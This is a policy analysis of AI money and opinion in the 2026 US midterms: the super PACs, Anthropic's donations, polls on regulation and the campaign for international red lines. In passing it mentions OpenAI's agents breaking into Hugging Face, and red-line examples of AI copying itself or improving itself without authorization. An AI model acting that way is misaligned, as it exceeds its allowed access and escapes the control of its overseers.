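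Donors hope to elect allies and to deter other politicians from opposing them. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* describes this as a message to other politicians not to cross the industry. If such a warning works, a super PAC that spends heavily in one race can get legislators elsewhere to drop their bills without spending anything against them.

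Those legislators have to believe that the money beat the candidate and that the super PAC can afford to do it again. They don't have to believe that voters agree with the donors, and the ads often don't mention the issue the donors care about. Gold reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that when a pro-industry super PAC backed Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, its first ad called him a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI.

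Brown's case also shows that a warning can lose its effect. He ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that such groups get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers now fear them less.

### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, copied Fairshake's approach and shares a strategist with it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. These amounts come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker White builds from federal filings. The network seeks allies in both parties through separate Democratic and Republican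 arms. In October 2026 it added a super PAC called Building the Future to support candidates who favor data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

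Many early reports did not mention that Anthropic restricted how its gifts could be used. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, described the February donation as support for a group backing candidates. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred the group from using its money to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

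The condition limits election spending less than it seems to. If a nonprofit spends $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and still keep elections below half of its budget. Education and electioneering can also look alike. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". Tax rules do not necessarily treat these advertisements as political activity, because they did not tell anyone how to vote.

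Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PACs, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Main aim** | One light federal standard in place of state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| **Democratic super PAC** | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| **Republican super PAC** | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
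| **Nonprofit** | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| **Funds raised, by its own count** | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| **Midterm spending, by press or own count** | At least $54 million (November 2026) | Over $63 million (November 2026) |
| **Spending on federal races in FEC filings** | $37.3 million (22 November 2026) | $20.8 million (9 July 2026) |

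The fundraising totals in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) are the groups' own claims. Leading the Future's filings show that its super PACs had raised $80.8 million by 22 November. Part of the difference between that figure and the group's claimed total may be money raised by its nonprofit, whose fundraising is not public, and pledges that donors never paid.

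The spending totals come from NDTV Profit, which used Public First's figure for its own network. Leading the Future's filings show about $17 million less than the press total. The lower number is probably right for congressional races, because it matches the sum of two other figures. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's spending in primaries at $27.4 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts its general election spending at about $10 million. The remaining $17 million may include state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for the winner, Byron Donalds.

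Public First's $63 million also seems to include more than congressional campaign advertising. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on House and Senate races. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.3 million leaves about $42 million for Public First and every smaller group. If the count is complete, at least $21 million of Public First's money went to something else, such as issue advertising, state races or transfers to other committees. The last filing-based total for the network, in Citation Needed's *Networks*, dates from July and is too old to confirm this or rule it out.

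In June 2026 Shaunna Thomas launched a third group, Guardrails Alliance, to fight candidates the industry supports. The group spent more than $1 million each against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Both candidates lost. Gomez lost to another of his critics, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group had supported with $300,000.

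### Alex Bores's defeat

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running for an open House seat in Manhattan, in a district so Democratic that the party's primary decides the winner. On 23 June 2026, the day Doug Fiefia won his primary in Utah, Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With most votes counted, Lasher led 39 percent to 35.

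Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, according to its federal filings. News reports put Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, but filings point to a somewhat lower figure. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, and subtracting Think Big's spending leaves about $13 million for Bores. Two other groups spent almost $6 million more supporting him. One was cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen's project, and the other drew on AI workers and people with links to the AI safety movement. Outside groups spent more than $19 million in total to help Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent to beat him.

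It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and Governor Hochul, who endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April, and polls in May showed the candidates within four points of each other.

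Bores gained ground while the industry was attacking him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had already reported that becoming the super PAC's first target gave his campaign a boost. But Bores also had months to introduce himself to voters and millions of dollars in friendly advertising, so the attacks may have hurt him less than these advantages helped. The race is just as awkward for safety donors, who spent $19 million and lost.

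Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, though he emphasized it less, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centers.

Leading the Future lost some of its own support because of the race. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

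The warning may still have frightened some legislators out of introducing bills, but bills that nobody introduced are hard to count. The FRONTIER Act, which six House members introduced a month after Bores lost, is a poor test because it would override state laws, which Leading the Future also wants. A better test will come in early 2027, when state legislators decide whether to propose stricter frontier laws. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money.

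### Two authors of state laws go to Congress

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in November. Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI Act, won in Colorado's 8th District, which a Republican had taken in 2024. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign, even though the state had since weakened the act.

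Both men know how to draft an AI bill and what companies will say against it, but they are only two new members out of 435. Public First may get more immediate help from Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. One of Public First's super PACs spent more than $1.6 million on her primary in March. NDTV Profit says she won narrowly, while Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed" to victory. If the race was close, it is one of the likelier cases in which AI money changed a result.

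Leading the Future can block bills through its allies in Congress even if those allies are a minority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." But a bill to override state laws also needs 60 votes, so a stalemate would leave the network's donors without the federal law they wanted.

Candidates can also accept a network's help and then disagree with it. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who won with about $1.1 million in support from Think Big, called for "federal guardrails". Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. But Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, emphasized "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation. He may well have held that view regardless of the support. Showing influence would require finding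 members who changed their position after the money arrived, which nobody has yet done for the new Congress.

### What a win rate measures

In the days after the election, NDTV Profit reported that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates had won, a rate of 59 percent. Leading the Future had 41 winners among 48 candidates, or 85 percent. Two of its races were still uncalled, and winning both would raise its rate to 90 percent.

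A high win rate shows mainly that a group is good at picking favorites, so Leading the Future's record of 41 wins among 48 endorsed candidates does not show that it was the more effective network. A group that endorsed 40 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each had a 25 percent chance would average about 41 wins without spending any money.

Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its money went to losing candidates.

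Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He takes this as a sign that the groups knew how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said instead that it concentrated on primaries because it thought advertising there did more to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Both explanations could be true. Members in safe seats are also useful to the groups because they tend to stay in Congress longer and may remember who helped them.

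The national swing to the Democrats also helps explain the results. In the closest races, a candidate's party predicts the result better than the opinions of the candidate's AI donors do, and most Republicans whom either network supported lost. Leading the Future was more exposed to the swing, since half of its reported spending supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. It backed Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina with more than $500,000 each, and both lost. Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida, a Democrat whom it had supported in his primary, won a hard race. The swing probably helped Rutinel too.

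Leading the Future spent more supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, than any other general election candidate. Press reports put the total between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, but federal filings showed $5.2 million by 22 November. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

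Her defeat is weak evidence that the money was useless. Much of it arrived in the final weeks, as her seat began to look vulnerable. Groups that rush to help candidates in trouble will lose often, even if their advertising wins votes. To measure the effect of AI money, a researcher would have to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates who did not, in the same party and in equally close races. There were too few such races in 2026 for a firm answer. Primaries make a somewhat fairer test, since the national swing between the parties does not affect them, but AI donors spent millions on both sides of the most expensive one.

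### Votes on data centers

Voters also decided local ballot measures on data centers. Stan counts 41 measures and reports that opponents of the centers won 40 of them, while NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

These results are lopsided, but they cover less of the country than the totals suggest. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some of the successful measures banned data centers or suspended construction, while others only changed zoning rules or required local approval. Local opponents are also most likely to get a measure on the ballot where they are already strong, so the places that voted are not a representative sample of American towns.

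Voting against a data center does not imply support for a frontier safety law. Many people who want independent audits of frontier models would be happy to have a data center nearby, and some people who would oppose one have never heard of SB 53. Residents may worry about electricity bills, water or land use, none of which depends on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A frontier safety law would not change their electricity bills. A town's ban on data centers would not require any company to test a model or report an accident, and the company could train the same model in another state.

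Hostility to data centers may still help safety advocates by making politicians less willing to side with AI companies. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But politicians can respond to angry residents without regulating frontier models, for example by making data centers pay more for their power. Several Democratic candidates had already campaigned on that idea in 2025. Even if advocates treat the ballot measures as a mandate for their own legislation, legislators could consider the problem solved once residents' electricity bills fall.

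The two causes could conflict. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national ban on data centers, which would slow AI development far more than any audit would. The ban would also hurt Anthropic, the safety network's largest known donor.

### Industry money on both sides

Anthropic, which sells AI models and competes with OpenAI, has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that critics accuse the company of wanting rules to hinder competitors. If they are right, the fight between the two networks is a commercial dispute that one side presents more appealingly. Anthropic says its concern about safety is genuine.

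The rules Anthropic supports would be a poor way to damage its rivals, though outsiders cannot check the company's motives. In its July announcement, Anthropic asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, all of which would apply to Anthropic itself. The state laws it has supported fall mainly on large developers, so they do little to keep small competitors out, and OpenAI can afford an auditor as easily as Anthropic can.

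Other requests in the same announcement fit the critics' account better. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures have security arguments in their favor, but they would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic.

The more serious worry is that Public First might avoid asking for measures that would badly hurt Anthropic, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a ban on AI systems that build their successors. Scripps News reported in September that half of Public First Action's $80 million had come from Anthropic, and a group that depends so heavily on one developer has a reason to protect it. This doesn't show that Public First has held back, but it would be reassuring if it campaigned for a bill that Anthropic opposed.

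Advocates could refuse Anthropic's money, but they would then have much less to spend against Leading the Future. Refusing it would also not make the movement independent of the industry, because its other donors include many employees of AI companies. Some politicians see little difference between the two networks. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in his race, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

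## Public opinion polls

Whether members of Congress will fear voters more than the AI industry's money depends on what voters want from AI policy and how much they care about it. Polls show fairly clearly that large majorities of Americans want rules for AI, even rules that slow it down. They are much weaker evidence of how many people will base their vote on the issue. Support for a particular bill can also shift by more than 30 points depending on how the question is worded.

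### What advocates do with a poll

A legislator who likes a bill may still worry that her voters will not. A poll that breaks down its results by party can reassure her, or frighten her if she was planning to vote no. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research group that favors regulation, is open about using polls this way. Its 2024 release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, describes the group's mission as channeling public feeling about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

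Polls also give reporters numbers to cite. AIPI shared an early survey only with Axios, which published it as *Exclusive poll* (2023). In that survey, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. People can keep quoting a good figure for months. When the first pro-industry super PAC ads appeared in late 2025, Gold quoted a Gallup finding that 80 percent of adults wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

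Advocates try to release polls while a decision is pending. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) came out on 29 May 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium on state AI laws.

Finally, a poll can test wording. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 percent for national security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. A lobbyist would learn from this to talk about standards and compare her bill with no regulation.

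### The rival polls on SB 1047

Both sides used polls in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a survey in May that found 77 percent support. The AI Policy Institute's first poll on the bill followed in July. In early August, when Anthropic was asking for amendments, the institute's *Poll* reported that 65 percent of Californians supported the bill as written, but legislators still amended it.

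The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision to survey 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August. Just before the final floor votes, the Chamber got Politico's California newsletter to report that 46 percent opposed the bill and 28 percent supported it. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber did not publish the full results until later that day. The questionnaire, which appears in Rosenblatt's memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), explains much of the gap.

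| | Bold Decision for the Chamber, August 2024 | AIPI, July 2024 | AIPI with a critic of the bill, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the bill would do** | Create a state agency to decide how companies can develop AI; potentially fine small startups tens of millions of dollars if they don't carry out bureaucrats' orders | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take appropriate precautions | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
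| **Argument for** | None | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | The same |
| **Argument against** | Companies might leave and take jobs with them | It would hit small and open-source developers hardest | It would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry |
| **Support** | 28% | 59% | 62% |
| **Oppose** | 46% | 20% | 25% |

Bold Decision's question did not mention catastrophic harm, which was the reason for the bill. The pollster also warned of fines on small startups, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Just before this question, respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, more than half the number the state had at the time.

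Wiener called it the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a fake survey that spreads a smear to many voters, and this was a real survey with a loaded question. The question's mention of a state agency had some basis in the bill.

AIPI's July question gave arguments from both sides (AI Policy Institute, *SB 1047 Survey*, 2024), but it was slightly leading, because few people will defend a company that causes a catastrophe after failing to take "appropriate precautions". To answer such criticism, AIPI wrote its September poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher skeptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. The September result of 62 percent is the most trustworthy of the three because a critic helped write the question.

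Later questions in the same survey were less favorable to the bill. After reading a longer set of arguments from both sides, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the survey named prominent people on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48 to 33. The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 15 as the questions came to resemble a real political fight. Because the questions differed, the drop doesn't measure lost support for the bill, but advocates should expect an early polling lead to shrink once well-known opponents speak up.

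The two sides also got different answers about who should regulate. Bold Decision found that 51 percent preferred federal policy and 25 percent state policy. In AIPI's September poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. The condition about Congress probably explains much of the difference.

None of these polls clearly decided anything. Legislators passed the bill despite the Chamber's figures, and Newsom vetoed it two weeks after AIPI's last survey.

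### What most Americans want

National polls agree on the general direction. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports Gallup's 80 percent figure, which is especially useful to advocates because Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is not a safety group. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded the project, which promotes American leadership in technology. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit with a clearer stake in the answer. The other results below come from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), the AIPI report of June 2026 and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

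| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project** | 2025; US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Rules 80%, speed 9% |
| **Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute** | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How should companies develop superhuman AI, if at all? | Never, or only once it is safe and controllable, 64%; as quickly as possible 5% |
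| **Beacon Research and Shaw & Company, for Fox News** | 12 to 15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully, 8 in 10; rapidly, 2 in 10 |
| **Hart Research and Public Opinion Strategies, for NBC News** | 27 February to 3 March 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits, or the reverse? | Risks 57%, benefits 34% |
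| **AIPI** | 10 to 11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation, with users responsible for illegal acts? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
| **AP-NORC** | Published October 2026; US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Each question has weaknesses. Gallup asked about AI safety and data security together, so someone worried only about stolen bank details would choose the rules. It also did not ask which rules people wanted. The Future of Life Institute's respondents first read a description of superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces this description, which covered benefits as well as risks but included the claim that AI systems might become superhuman within months or weeks of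 matching human experts. Still, the pollsters had different sponsors and asked different questions, and none found a majority for faster AI development.

The prospect of China leading in AI persuades some Americans to support faster development. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) also found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 supported stricter rules, even when the question suggested that the United States might lose its lead.

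People who want rules do not necessarily trust the government to write them, and many adults also distrust companies. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center study cited by the Future of Life Institute, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. The shift probably happened because Republicans now ran the government. In the NBC poll, 20 percent thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19 percent thought Democrats would, and 33 percent chose neither.

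AIPI's results by age need particular caution. AIPI found that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older, but other surveys suggest the opposite. NBC found the most negative views among voters under 35, and AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Gallup (2026) reported that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent. AIPI recruits from opt-in online panels, and Pew has warned that young people in such panels often give unreliable answers.

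### Bans, red lines and treaties

Support for banning local data centers depends heavily on the alternative. In a June 2026 AIPI poll, 57 percent of voters chose a ban over data centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent chose it over data centers with safety rules and job protections.

Support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's followed a similar pattern. The ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17 but lost to mandatory standards by 66 to 21. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is close to a red line, but respondents only had to agree or disagree, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. If advocates cite the 82 percent to support a ban, opponents can reply that only 21 percent preferred a ban to mandatory standards.

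The headline questions in these surveys ask about international cooperation but not about a treaty. AIPI found that 55 percent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 42 percent wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with only the closest allies and 14 percent alone. Because Gallup asked about developing AI, the answers aren't evidence of support for limiting it. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organizations first, narrowly ahead of national regulators.

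A useful poll question on red lines would name a prohibited act, such as letting AI copy itself without authorization, and ask whether the United States should ban it alone, only if China does too, or not at all. Coordination with allies is much easier to support than such a ban because it commits nobody to giving anything up.

### Jobs, bills and loss of control

People give several reasons for wanting AI regulation, and many have little to do with frontier models. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the result doesn't show which they would prioritize.

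Questions about the size of each risk separate public concerns better. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll about possible results of AI's growth. In the poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Sixty-two percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 percent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

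Extinction is the most extreme form of loss of control, so the 33 percent understates how many people worry about losing control of AI. Someone alarmed by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might have chosen hacking instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults that September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even more worried about people using AI models to harm others. Most wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

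In an August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by the survey researchers behind the poll. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Another 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

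It is harder to estimate how much of the worry is about children, because none of the risks reported from the ABC poll covers them directly. But politicians respond to concern for children, as the defeat of the 2025 moratorium showed.

Advocates of frontier safety laws can claim broad support for their proposals, but their supporters also back campaigns about jobs, electricity and chatbots.

### How much voters care

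Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes, as distinct from what they think about it. AI long had very little salience, so a politician could ignore even an 80 percent majority whose votes didn't depend on the issue. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and through 2025 usually 1 percent or fewer named AI or any other technology. AIPI acknowledged in 2024 that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

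By May 2026, AI regulation seemed more pressing to voters. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40 percent of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent thought it very urgent. But people can call any number of issues urgent, so these answers don't show how voters rank AI regulation against other issues.

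In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and more than half called a related issue important to their vote. Accounts differ on what that issue was. Lau and colleagues describe it as AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as data centers alone, which 23 percent called crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers". The networks have usually shared exit poll data, so this may well be the same question rather than independent confirmation.

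If the question was about data centers, the 56 percent includes people who were thinking only of their electricity bills. The figure is also low compared with those for other issues in the same election. CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same about the cost of living.

In CNN's early exit poll figures, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39 percent of voters chose the economy as their single top issue, 32 percent democracy, 14 percent immigration, 8 percent health care, 4 percent foreign policy and 3 percent crime. These six figures add up to 100 percent, so AI was probably not on the list, and the poll can't show that it ranked below crime. Its absence would show only that the pollsters did not expect many voters to choose it.

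According to CBS, most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area, yet they overwhelmingly voted Republican. The August survey found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Data centers may have moved some votes, but people who already preferred the Democrats may instead have adopted the party's view of data centers during the campaign.

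Data centers clearly mattered more in 2026 than AI had in earlier elections, but nobody has shown the same for frontier safety laws. Pollsters could test this better by describing two candidates who differ on independent audits as well as on taxes, abortion and other familiar issues, then measuring how many votes the audit position changes.

### Whether policy follows opinion

Political scientists disagree about how often majorities get the policies they want. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied several hundred shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more often on salient issues.

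*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. Gilens and Page found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once they accounted for the views of the other two groups. They also found a strong bias toward the status quo. Even when 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

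In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien used the same data and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more than half the time. Average citizens therefore often get what they want, but perhaps only because wealthier people want it too. So much agreement also makes it hard to tell statistically whose opinion mattered.

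Liking AI does not seem to make people oppose rules for it. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that 54 percent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favorable view of AI in April 2026, compared with 43 percent of all voters. But the Future of Life Institute's poll found that regulation was popular in high-income households too.

State governments don't always follow opinion either. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with opinion in each state and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on salient issues.

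A poll may not settle what a bill should contain, even when a majority is clear. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 16 percent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passed federal legislation. AIPI combined the last two groups to report that 70 percent wanted states to keep some authority. But a supporter of the FRONTIER Act could add the 50 percent to the 16 and claim that two thirds would accept federal preemption once Congress had acted. The question didn't cover whether states should be able to go further than the federal law, which is what Trahan and Obernolte disagree about.

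Experiments with legislators offer some guidance on how to use polls. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 sitting legislators to view online data on their constituents' opinions, but only 11 percent looked. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

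The New Mexico legislators received a poll of their own voters about one pending vote, whereas most AI polls are national and ask about general principles. AIPI's sample of 1,007 averages about two people per House district, so a member of Congress can learn almost nothing from it about her own constituents.

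## The campaign for international red lines and its trace in American bills

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked all governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. By early December they had reached no such agreement. The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, although it had agreed to talks with China and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. One American bill contains limits that resemble a few of the campaign's examples, but there is no sign that its sponsors got them from the campaign.

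### Who signed the Call

Three groups organized the Call: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit in Paris; The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations had signed by then. In 2026 the Global Call for AI Red Lines listed more than 300 people and 90 organizations as signatories.

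Several signatories hold senior jobs at American AI companies. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Their employers did not sign as organizations, although the Chinese developer Z.ai did.

Some of the Americans behind state bills also signed the Call, including Scott Wiener, Encode and the Center for AI Safety. Wiener's SB 53 had already passed the California legislature when the Call appeared, and Newsom signed it a week later, so being shut out in California does not explain why they turned to other governments. Sikkink expects activists in an insider-outsider coalition to use international work as a supplement to domestic work. But signing takes minutes, so the signatures are weak evidence of how much help these advocates expected from abroad.

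### What the organizers mean by a red line

The Call does not specify which acts to forbid. Its signatories ask for "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organizers list ten examples on their website but endorse none of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. Six limit what people may do with AI, such as leaving a nuclear launch decision to it, and the other four limit what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without authorization.

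The organizers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". But their examples are easier to agree on while the wording leaves the difficult questions open. One would prohibit deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". That could cover a model that explains something also found in a chemistry textbook, or only one that enables someone to build a weapon when they would otherwise have failed. Another would prohibit systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so a lawmaker would have to decide whether a manager who approves a project has authorized every step the model then takes.

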